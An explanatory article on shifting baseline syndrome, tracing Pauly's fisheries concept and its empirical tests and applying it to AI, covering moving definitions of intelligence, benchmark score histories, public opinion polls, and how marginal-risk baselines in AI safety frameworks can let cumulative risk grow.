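# Shifting baseline syndrome and the normalization of AI capabilities and risk

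## Pauly's idea and how it has been tested

A baseline is the earlier state or other reference point against which people measure change. In shifting baseline syndrome, newer baselines gradually replace old ones because each generation judges change from what it first knew. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly coined the term in 1995 to explain why his profession underestimated how far fish stocks had fallen. Conservation researchers have since looked for the same effect in how people think about birds, forests, water and weather.

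Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) rarely use Pauly's term. They write about "moving goalposts", "risk creep" or a "boiling frog", meaning that people get used to what AI systems can do, or that developers get used to risks they would once have refused. Both look like Pauly's syndrome, but the likeness is hard to establish, partly because the syndrome is difficult to demonstrate even among fishers.

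### The 1995 essay

Pauly wrote his essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, after someone failed to deliver a one-page piece to *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* and the editor asked him for anything that would fill the space. He recalled this in *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"* (2017), an interview by the ocean conservation group Oceana.

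Pauly argued that fisheries scientists judge change against the size and species mix of the stocks they found at the start of their careers. They notice when those stocks decline, but the next generation takes the depleted stocks as its baseline. This can hide the full decline even when everyone reads the data correctly. If a stock halves during each of three scientists' successive careers, only an eighth of the original fish remain, yet each scientist has measured a loss of one half. If the third scientist is then asked to restore the stock to normal, the target will be a quarter of the original stock.

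The error therefore affects both estimates of the losses from overfishing and targets for recovery. Pauly's later examples concern the targets. US law requires managers to rebuild depleted stocks, but Pauly told Oceana that they usually take the 1980s as the reference, when large foreign fleets were working the American coast and some stocks had already collapsed. George Monbiot, an environmental writer who was interviewed with him, gave a parallel example from the North Sea, where managers measure recovery against 1970, after roughly a century of mechanised fishing.

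As a remedy, Pauly wanted fisheries scientists to treat old accounts of fish, the "anecdotes" of his essay's title, as data. In the 1920s the grandfather of one of his colleagues fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna, for which there was no market, annoyed him by getting tangled in his nets. By 1995 the bluefin had all but vanished from those waters, and Pauly held that the grandfather's complaint was as factual as a temperature reading and should count in any account of where the species used to live. Fisheries science had no procedure for using it. Fisheries scientists tend to dismiss old reports of bigger fish or denser shoals than any seen today as stories, whereas astronomers work with Sumerian and Chinese records of eclipses and star positions that are thousands of years old.

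One reasonable objection to relying on old accounts is that they can be wrong or exaggerated, and a manager who trusts a bad one may set a bad quota. Many modern stock assessments also account for past fishing, by including historical catches or by estimating how depleted a stock was when good records began. But official numbers can be biased too. While reconstructing the world's catches, Pauly found that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization corrected its recent figures for missing data but not its older ones, which made a steep fall in catches look like stability. He calls this "presentist bias", and it can occur even if scientists haven't forgotten what the past was like.

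Reconstructing the past also doesn't settle which period to use as the baseline. Pauly favours about 1880 as an aspirational goal for the oceans, because steam trawlers first appeared around England then and the decades since are well documented, but his own catch reconstruction starts in 1950. Monbiot would look further back, to the first European accounts of the North American coast. Pauly conceded to Oceana that any choice of date is ultimately arbitrary.

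### Three generations in the Gulf of California

The idea circulated widely for ten years before Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested it quantitatively in 2005. They interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had dropped steeply over the previous 60 years, and asked which species and fishing grounds had once been rich but were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young ones. Old fishers also reported catching up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a very large reef fish, on their best day ever as young fishers did on theirs. A regression accounted for 62% of the variation in these catches.

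Some of that gap would appear even without the syndrome. Someone with forty more years at sea has had more time to watch species disappear and more chances at an exceptional day. The survey found no sign that younger fishers had experienced losses at a slower rate than older ones, so longer careers could explain much of the difference in the counts. But they could hardly explain the 25-fold difference in grouper catch, which points to a real collapse. The finding closest to Pauly's claim is that few of the young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common or that the grounds near the shore had ever been productive, even though people who remembered both were still alive, many of them presumably in the same ports.

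### Telling forgetting from a short career

A difference between age groups is therefore weak evidence of forgetting. If a wood held 100 pairs of some bird in 1960, 50 in 1990 and 25 in 2020, a villager who arrived in 1960 would report a loss of three quarters, and one who arrived in 1990 would report a loss of half. Both would be right. The younger villager shows the syndrome only if he guesses that there were 50 pairs in 1960, or calls 50 the natural number. An age gap could also appear if the bird had never declined and older villagers simply thought everything was better in their youth. The absence of a gap proves little either, since old and young may share the same mistaken picture of the past.

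Sarah Papworth and colleagues addressed these ambiguities in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009) by setting two conditions for diagnosing the syndrome. The environment must have changed, and the changes that people perceive must be consistent with biological data on the same place and period. If both conditions hold and perceptions differ with age or experience, the likely cause is generational amnesia, in which knowledge of past conditions disappears because older people don't pass on their experience. If people instead believe that today's conditions also held earlier in their own lives, the cause is personal amnesia, which means they have forgotten how things were. Papworth and colleagues found signs of both kinds of amnesia in a Yorkshire village, where they could compare residents' accounts of local birds with monitoring records.

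Jones, Turvey and colleagues, including Papworth, ran a larger test of the same kind in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (2020). They asked 330 people online how ten British bird species had fared over the long term and compared the answers with a national dataset. Older participants' answers matched the data significantly better than younger participants' did. Older participants were also more likely to see a need for conservation action for three declining species. This is better evidence than an age gap alone, because the dataset shows which group was closer to the truth. The study also links the lost knowledge to weaker demand for protection.

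A follow-up study of practitioners had the opposite result. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) reports interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor birds in England, manage their populations or set targets for them. When asked for the current, maximum and target abundance of six species, experienced and inexperienced participants gave answers that did not differ significantly. The sample was small, but a power analysis indicated that any effect a larger one might reveal would be too small to matter in practice. The result bears directly on Pauly's claim because these people are the closest counterpart to the scientists in his essay. One possible explanation is that British birds are unusually well counted, so newcomers can look up the figures for 1970 instead of relying on memory.

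Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of how people of different ages perceived environmental change. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 (86%) of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction. This was true of 22 of the 23 measures for depleted natural resources, mostly fisheries, and 24 of the 31 for climate.

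These figures need some discounting. Soga and Gaston could not pool the studies statistically, so they counted the direction of each effect and ignored its size and significance. Including the 13 unclear or conflicting measures in the denominator lowers the 86% to 71%. The studies scored an average of 2 out of 5 for quality, and only half of the measures came with a check for any confounding factor, such as gender. Soga and Gaston also warn that fisheries researchers who found no age effect may never have published. The size of the effect varies widely. In one Italian study the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did, while other studies found almost no difference between generations. Most important here, the review did not require studies to have an independent record of the environment, so many of the 55 measures establish an age gap of the kind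 that Papworth and colleagues thought insufficient. The review makes a good case that such gaps are widespread, but the evidence that they come from forgetting is limited to the few studies with biological data.

### Baselines that move within a few years

In Pauly's account, people's sense of normal resets as one generation of researchers replaces another. That is too slow to explain much about AI, whose abilities change markedly within a year or two, but research on weather suggests that people's sense of normal can reset much faster.

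In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used Twitter to measure what people find worth mentioning. They collected 2.18 billion posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, identified those about weather by their vocabulary, and counted them by county and week. They then compared the counts with how far local temperatures departed from the 1981–1990 average for that county and time of year. Some places and seasons had warmed since the 1980s, while others had barely changed or had cooled, so the researchers could test whether the same unusual temperature drew fewer comments where people had already had several years of it.

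It did. A cold spell 3 °C below the old average set off a burst of posts where it was new, and no detectable burst where people had lived through such cold for more than five years running. Remarks about humid heat faded faster still, though the estimates there are less precise. From the rate of fading, Moore and colleagues worked out the baseline that people were implicitly using. In year *y* it is a weighted average of past temperatures:

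B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

Here T(y−k) is the temperature *k* years earlier for the same county and week. Each weight w is that year's estimated influence on how remarkable the present seems, divided by the total for all seven years, so the weights add up to one. The years from two to four years earlier have the largest weights. The formula excludes weather from more than eight years earlier.

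People might have commented less because they had adapted, with better heating or warmer coats, and the cold no longer bothered them. To check, the researchers scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. Moore and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the fable of the frog that stays in slowly heating water.

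Under this formula, if temperature rises steadily by *r* degrees a year and the baseline trails the present by *m* years on average, the gap between present and baseline temperatures stays at *r* × *m* however long the warming lasts. At 0.05 °C a year and a lag of four years, people would experience every year as 0.2 °C warmer than normal, and ordinary variation between years would easily hide so small a gap. The team's projections show this pattern in 40 simulations of a high-emissions century. Temperatures climb far above the 1981–2010 average but stay only slightly above the moving baseline, and they fall below that baseline in 26% of years.

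The posts measure attention. A person who no longer tweets about a mild January may still remember that Januaries used to be colder, so the study shows that the reference point moved but not that people forgot the earlier one. It also tracks counties rather than individuals. A preliminary regression suggests that the moving baseline also affects belief in climate change, which varied between counties with temperature relative to the recent baseline, even after controlling for warming since the 1980s. Moore and colleagues add that people may normalise storms, floods and wildfires less readily than average temperatures.

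*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) has since provided a test of sorts of that last point, that some changes are harder to get used to than others. Liu and colleagues showed people one of two graphs about the climate of a fictional town. One showed winter temperatures, a continuous quantity, and the other showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The data for the two graphs had matched correlations, so the underlying trends were equally strong. Across 799 participants, those who saw the lake graph judged the impact of climate change to be 0.40 standard deviations greater (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, participants who saw the lake graph also thought that the temperature had changed more, although their graph contained no temperatures. Real records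 of lakes and temperatures gave consistent results.

The researchers looked for the reason in a follow-up with 398 people. Participants said whether they saw a sudden shift in the data and picked the year it happened. Those shown the yes-or-no graph reported a shift more often and agreed more closely on the year. The underlying trend had no such break, so the researchers call the effect an "illusion" of sudden change.

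Every participant in this experiment could see the full record, so memory played no part, yet gradual change still looked minor. Pauly's remedy of using old accounts may therefore be insufficient on its own if readers see them presented as a gently sloping line. The finding is also a reason not to trust thresholds too much, because a yes-or-no measure gets people to notice a trend by making it look more abrupt than it is. The study measured perceived impact, so it doesn't show whether anyone acts differently as a result.

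### What a comparison with AI has to show

Benchmarks and safety frameworks are the two kinds of record that matter most when applying the idea to AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and with earlier ones. Benchmarks bear on how people judge the ability of AI systems. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. These policies bear on what developers accept as safe practice.

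If we adapt the conditions of Papworth and colleagues, showing that baselines have shifted in AI requires evidence of three things: a real change, a reference point that moved with it, and the loss of the earlier reference point. The evidence of change must come from something other than people's impressions, such as the bird counts used in Britain. Benchmark scores can provide it for abilities, but it is harder to get for risk because there is no comparable count of dangers.

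Showing that the reference point moved requires evidence of a change in the standard people apply, not just in their mood. The AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, would be such a change. So would a developer's decision to assess only marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, if that baseline includes models its competitors released last year.

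Shifting baseline syndrome requires that the people making a judgment no longer know the older standard, or no longer use it and don't notice the difference. Casual comparisons tend to skip this condition. People often revise standards for good reasons, and a developer that announces a rule change and explains it has not forgotten the old rule. Most old benchmark results and policy versions remain available, so AI is closer to the case of England's well-counted birds than to that of the Gulf of California, but these records help only if people consult them.

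The speed of AI progress also complicates the comparison with climate. If the gap people perceive is the rate of change multiplied by the lag of their baseline, fast change should stay noticeable even to people whose baseline moves quickly. AI changes a great deal in four years, while the climate warms by a fraction of a degree. For shifting baselines to make AI seem unremarkable, people's reference points would have to trail the technology by only months, or their attention would have to work differently than it does with weather.

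The direction of change also differs. A moving baseline in fisheries hides a decline in fish stocks, whereas in AI it would hide a rise in abilities, and perhaps the risks that come with it. The two cases share only the resetting of the reference point. Conservationists use the term "lifting baselines" for cases where a population recovers and newcomers take the higher level as normal, but they have seldom observed this. The study of English bird practitioners found a hint of it in one species out of six. Soga and Gaston found that younger people held the higher baseline in only 9 of 64 measures, in a literature that is mostly about environments getting worse.

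## How people judge AI as it becomes familiar

People's standards for AI can change in two ways, which writers often confuse. In the AI effect, people change their definition of intelligence. In habituation, they respond less and less to something they meet every day, whether or not they consider it intelligent. Either can happen without the other. A chess player may deny that her chess program is intelligent and still marvel at its moves, while an office worker may feel sure that a chatbot is intelligent but no longer find it exciting.

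### Definitions that move and wonders that fade

Writers usually trace the AI effect to Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, who noticed that each time a computer managed something new, critics said it wasn't real thinking. Hawley (2019), in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same shift in a near-folklore definition of AI as a computer doing "what we used to think only a human could do". Speech recognition counted as AI while it was hard, but once phones and smart speakers did it reliably, many of their owners came to see it as just a tool. Hawley treats the remark "That's not really AI, that's just..." as a sign of this shift, though he points out that it is ambiguous. The speaker may have changed her mind about the technology, or she may always have reserved the term "AI" for a machine with the full range of human abilities, in which case her standard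 hasn't changed.

Hawley also quotes a joke by the novelist Douglas Adams that resembles Pauly's idea: whatever is in the world when you are born seems normal, and whatever people invent after you turn 35 is against the natural order of things. But the AI effect can occur within one generation. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025), Deni Ellis Béchard recalls that people treated chess as a symbol of thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it quickly lost its importance in discussions of intelligence. He adds that the news media barely noticed in 2025 when GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, passed the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Either effect could explain the lack of attention. Editors may have decided that the test no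 longer measured intelligence, or they may have grown bored with AI milestones. Béchard offers only an impression of the coverage, but researchers could check it by counting articles about each milestone, much as Moore and colleagues counted posts about the weather.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes habituation in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. After some initial shock, he writes, most people are "pretty used to" living with AI. Someone amazed that a system can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel; as he puts it, "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". He predicts that expectations and capabilities will keep rising at the same rate, which would keep the gap between them constant, as in the weather study's formula for steady warming. He doesn't think people have lost the older reference point, though, since he asks readers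 to remember how the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020.

Altman's essay contains no data on how people feel, and he has an interest in a calm public. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please! that is broadly sympathetic to his thesis, points out that presenting superintelligence as gradual makes radical change easier to accept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, disputes that people have become used to AI. He writes about AI constantly and still hasn't found time to work out everything the newest models can do. In his view, people are busy, so they take the easiest benefits, ignore the rest and tell themselves they are used to it. If he is right, they are judging AI by an outdated baseline and could be startled the next time they look closely.

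### Experiments on what makes people human

Santoro and Monin (2023), in *The AI Effect*, tested a related idea in five studies with 5,111 participants. They had noticed how people reacted to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top players at the board game Go. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), an article for Stanford's business school, reports that people discussing such milestones tended to turn to what AI could not yet do.

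Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten as distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour and being moral. Ratings by 200 people confirmed the division. About 800 others read an article, either on "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or on the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further studies examined two other explanations, that participants were treating a non-human thing as human or guessing what the researchers wanted. The last study found that merely mentioning AI advances was enough to produce the shift. The abstract and the researchers' own summary give the direction of the shift but not its size.

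Santoro and Monin call this result the "AI Effect", but it differs importantly from McCorduck's. Participants who had just read about clever machines gave more weight to the attributes machines lacked, but they still rated shared attributes such as logic and language as just as essential to being human. Santoro and Monin had predicted that those ratings would fall. Participants were also judging humanity, which is broader than intelligence.

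The experiments also cannot show forgetting. Each group contained different people, who gave their ratings soon after reading, so no one had an earlier judgement to forget. To test for personal amnesia, researchers would have to question the same people years apart and ask them to recall their first answers. The experiments don't measure habituation either, because they record responses to fresh news. Santoro and Monin collected their data before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they leave open whether regular users will become "inured" to further advances.

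Related studies are mixed. In experiments described by Kellogg Insight, a business-school magazine, people who read about the threat of automation leaned towards creative rather than technical training, and towards employers that stressed a creative culture. This fits Santoro and Monin's result and extends it from ratings to preferences about work. But Kim and McGill, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that machines with social and emotional skills can make real people seem less human, because observers' judgement of people shifts towards their lower judgement of the machine. When the machine had abilities incompatible with being human, judgements of people shifted away from those of the machine instead. So as AI gets better at humour and conversation, people may not keep emphasising whatever it still lacks.

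### What the test scores record

AI's abilities rose steeply while these attitudes were forming, as three benchmarks show.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025, original problems) | 97.6% (September 2026, revised problems) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026, with tools) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026, with an adapter) |

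Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 highly specialized questions from many disciplines, including one on translating ancient Palmyrene script. The title of *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) was fair in January 2026. Ten months later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had answered nearly three quarters of the questions correctly, though the model used tools, so its result is only roughly comparable with the early score.

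FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. On its hardest section, Tier 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. That access doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.4 Pro's higher score, because the model solved 55% of the problems Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the ones OpenAI had access to.

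Epoch then audited the whole benchmark, found errors in 42% of the problems, and released a corrected version in June 2026. Digital Applied (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rounded 98% for the company's model. Some of the rise from 38% to 88% may come from the corrections, since a model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong. The old scores remain available, but they can't simply be plotted on the same curve as the new ones.

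The ARC-AGI series of AI tests deliberately resets its scale by introducing harder versions. AI researcher François Chollet devised the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, using visual puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI's o3 scored about 80% on it in late 2024. A harder second version followed in early 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the series, announced that humans scored 100% on this version and the leading AI systems scored 0.26%.

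Anyone who started following AI that month could have concluded that it was hopeless at reasoning, although the same systems were doing well on the two earlier versions of the test. That conclusion would soon have been outdated. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later. GPT-6 Astra then solved almost everything in September.

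The size of that last jump depends on the software connecting the model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledges that it had expected such efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from machines.

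Across the three versions, the headline score climbs, drops back close to zero and climbs again, while the ability behind it rises throughout. There is good reason to replace a test once systems score close to 100%, because it can no longer register improvement and someone who kept watching it would think progress had stopped. ARC Prize also publishes the scores for all three versions in one table, so a new test need not make people forget the old one. Its yearly contest allows comparison on a single scale. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

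### The dispute over general intelligence

High scores have not settled whether AI has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The definition also has commercial consequences. Béchard explains that Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares it has reached AGI, and that since October 2025 an expert panel has to verify any such declaration.

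Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that existing language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, they say that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, which no individual person has, or a human way of thinking, since other kinds of mind should not be ruled out. They describe three levels of evidence (conversational, expert and superhuman) and say that current models have reached the first two. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of Turing-test conversations, and models have performed at gold-medal level in olympiads. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human makes. In their view, critics have dropped the tests that machines passed and now demand things they would never demand of a person.

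In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new and varied environments, and that those who announce its arrival are the ones who have diluted this into good performance on benchmarks. Developers can train for a benchmark, and the Turing test was always easy to exploit. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed it years ago with conversational tricks.

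Each side can point to a real earlier standard. Turing proposed his test in 1950, and the idea of AGI spread in the 2000s because researchers wanted something broader than skill at single tasks. The two sides also disagree about whether general intelligence requires a system to set its own goals, which further test scores will not resolve. Chen and his colleagues compare a language model to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when asked, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues count autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the original requirements.

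However, some of the sceptics' factual claims are now harder to defend. They wrote that high benchmark scores are often poor evidence that a system can cope with novelty, but in ARC-AGI-3, systems play unfamiliar games without being told the aim, and the best models now finish them in fewer moves than people need. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are closed and predictable in ways the world is not, so a narrower version of the objection still holds.

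Philosophers raised other difficulties in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and his colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as human-centred bias. Tim Maudlin argued that it matters how a system produces its behaviour, because a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without any intelligence. This objection is decades old, so it wasn't invented to escape the latest results. Its drawback is that no performance, however good, could be enough by itself to show that a system is intelligent.

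Another defence of moving goalposts is that a machine's success at a test can teach us what the test was measuring. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, applies this to chess. People once assumed that a chess-playing computer would have to think, because the only chess players they knew were human. Programmers then built machines that won largely by searching through possible moves, which showed that the assumption was wrong. Likewise, GPT-4's high mark in a biology exam suggested that broad knowledge and shallow reasoning were enough to pass it. The argument is fair for chess, but anyone can make it after any success. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that this leads to a "god of the gaps" view, in which the list of things that supposedly prove human superiority keeps shrinking.

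### Telling a new standard from a withdrawn one

*Summits and Goalposts* (2026), an essay by a university teacher who posts as gus1365199, offers a way to judge whether people who raise the bar for AI are learning from the evidence or evading it. It borrows a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers calculated where an unseen planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to fit awkward observations and predicted nothing new. By analogy, people can fairly raise the bar for AI if they state a new, testable standard before machines meet it, but they are protecting a conclusion if they only withdraw the old standard.

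The ARC-AGI series mostly passes. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed the same, and each version specified new abilities to test while machines were still bad at them. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, although Semafor described it as a test that would warn when AGI arrived. Since Astra's result, the foundation has said it is exploring tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Until it publishes one with a scoring rule, it has only promised a way to check its claim that a gap remains.

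The blogger at Second Thoughts does fairly well too, because he named what was still missing, such as long-term memory and extended, iterative work. Those who shrugged off the Turing test in 2025 without proposing an alternative do less well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are a mixed case. They endorse a 2025 definition of AGI that a system could meet, since it scores systems on ten abilities. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that GPT-5 scored 57% on it. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also insist that success across many benchmarks is insufficient, without saying what result would change their minds.

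Todd went through four prominent definitions in spring 2026 and concluded that the models of the time met none of them. He also resists the label because people who hear that AGI is already here, and see life going on much as before, may decide that AGI was never a big deal and ignore warnings about the much more capable systems he expects. A low bar can therefore make AI seem ordinary, just as a rising one can. Both sides still quote Turing and the early definitions of AGI at each other, so they are arguing about which baseline to use and show little sign of the amnesia that Pauly described.

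### Concern about AI in opinion polls

Americans' concern about AI barely fell between 2023 and 2025, although the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled, to about a third. If people were getting used to the risks of AI as well as to its abilities, their concern should have fallen more as its use spread. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

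Polls from autumn 2026 show no sign that concern about AI later collapsed, though their questions differ from Pew's, so the results cannot extend its series. In October, AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Faster, Please! cites a Pew finding that 56% of AI experts viewed AI positively, compared with 17% of the public. Familiarity might have reassured the experts, but people who already liked AI were also more likely to make a career of it, and a single survey cannot separate these explanations. Pew's question about concern and excitement covers every worry from lost jobs to catastrophe, so it cannot show whether people are getting used to one danger while growing more afraid of another.

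The period after 2023, when concern stayed level, is the hardest to interpret. AI improved enormously over those two years, so concern should have kept rising if it depended on AI's abilities, or fallen if people had just got used to AI. The level trend could mean that people judge AI against a recent baseline and react to the speed of change, as Twitter users seem to do with the weather. It could equally well mean that most people made up their minds in 2023 and have not thought much about AI since.

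## How the choice of baseline changes measured risk

When AI developers decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, they usually ask how much danger it adds to a baseline, meaning some existing situation. The same model can look alarming or harmless depending on the baseline they choose. Some developers publish the comparisons they intend to make, so anyone can work out how a moving baseline would hide a rise in risk.

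### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, not compared with a baseline. Regulators of older dangerous technologies often limit it directly. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model adds. If some kind of terrorist attack has a 3% chance of happening next year without the model and 3.2% with it, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points.

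In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) generally prefer limits on marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They would state those limits as an amount of added harm rather than a percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Absolute risk is also very hard to estimate for AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from and that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and society's weak points. Comparing an AI system with a baseline avoids some of these problems. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that organisations that want to replace an existing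 process with an AI system often can't find out how frequently either one is wrong, but can still compare the two. However, people may consider the old process safe only by convention, in which case a favourable comparison shows little about how safe the AI system is.

### What to compare a model with

One possible baseline is a world without modern AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts can estimate the risk in that world. They break a scenario such as a cyberattack into parts and put a number on each, using historical rates, case studies and expert advice. They then estimate the numbers again for attackers who can use language models, and the difference between the two risk estimates is the marginal risk.

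Another option is a fixed past year, such as 2023. This gives every later model the same starting point, but threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper after 2023, a biological attack would be easier today even if nobody had built another language model, and a simple comparison with 2023 would overstate AI's contribution.

Developers can avoid that error by comparing a new model with a recent one. This may be the developer's own previous model, as in the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or a competitor's model that is already on the market. Both baselines become more capable as the technology improves.

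Chen and Alaga (2025) reduce these options to two in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest AI models already available. Suppose that the attack with a 3% chance would have had only a 1% chance without modern AI, and that the new model can do everything the existing ones can and slightly more. The new model then adds 0.2 percentage points of risk against the post-AI baseline and 2.2 points, eleven times as much, against the pre-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but a developer with a limit of one point would release the model if it used the post-AI baseline and hold it back if it used the pre-AI baseline.

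Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. Someone who reads that a model adds little risk may therefore not know which baseline it was compared with. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer that looked only at the latest increase could fail to notice that the combined risk had become unacceptable.

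### How small increases add up

Let R(k) be the total risk after release *k*, and R(0) the risk before the first release. A developer that compares each release with the situation just before it checks only that

R(k) − R(k−1) ≤ d

where *d* is the largest increase it allows. Adding up these checks for *n* releases cancels everything except the first and last levels of risk:

R(n) − R(0) ≤ n × d

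The rule limits the total increase, but the limit grows with every release. If the developer instead checked R(k) − R(0) each time, the total increase could never exceed *d*.

Suppose that ten releases each add 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of some disaster, and that the limit on added risk is 1 point. If the developer compares each release only with its predecessor, all ten pass, and together they add 5 points of risk, five times the limit. If it measures from a fixed starting point instead, the first two releases pass and the third fails, because it brings the total to 1.5 points.

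Testing each model against a pre-AI baseline would catch this buildup if each model were a more capable replacement for the last, because the tenth model would carry all the accumulated danger and raise risk by 5 points compared with a world without AI. But if the ten models posed separate dangers, for example because each could malfunction in its own way, each would raise risk by only 0.5 points against that baseline and would still pass. When developers assess one model at a time, even against a fixed baseline, someone therefore also has to add up the risk from all of them.

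The AI researcher David Scott Krueger, who thinks marginal risk is a bad basis for AI policy, has pointed out another loophole. A developer whose next model would add too much risk can instead make several smaller releases and reach the same level of risk just as quickly. In the example, a single release that added 5 points would fail, but ten half-point releases over the same period would all pass. A limit on how much risk a developer may add each year would remove the advantage of smaller releases, though Krueger had not seen anyone propose one. The limit would also have to cover the whole industry, because ten companies that each added one point a month would together add about ten points a month.

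American rocket launch rules show how regulators can divide up total risk without letting it grow. Koessler and colleagues report that the industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for the risks from debris, toxic release and blast. A single combined limit of 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the old ones, later replaced them. By the same logic, a regulator willing to accept one extra point of risk over ten AI releases would allow each release a tenth of a point. This is harder to apply to AI because developers decide for themselves how many models to release, whereas the three launch hazards were known in advance.

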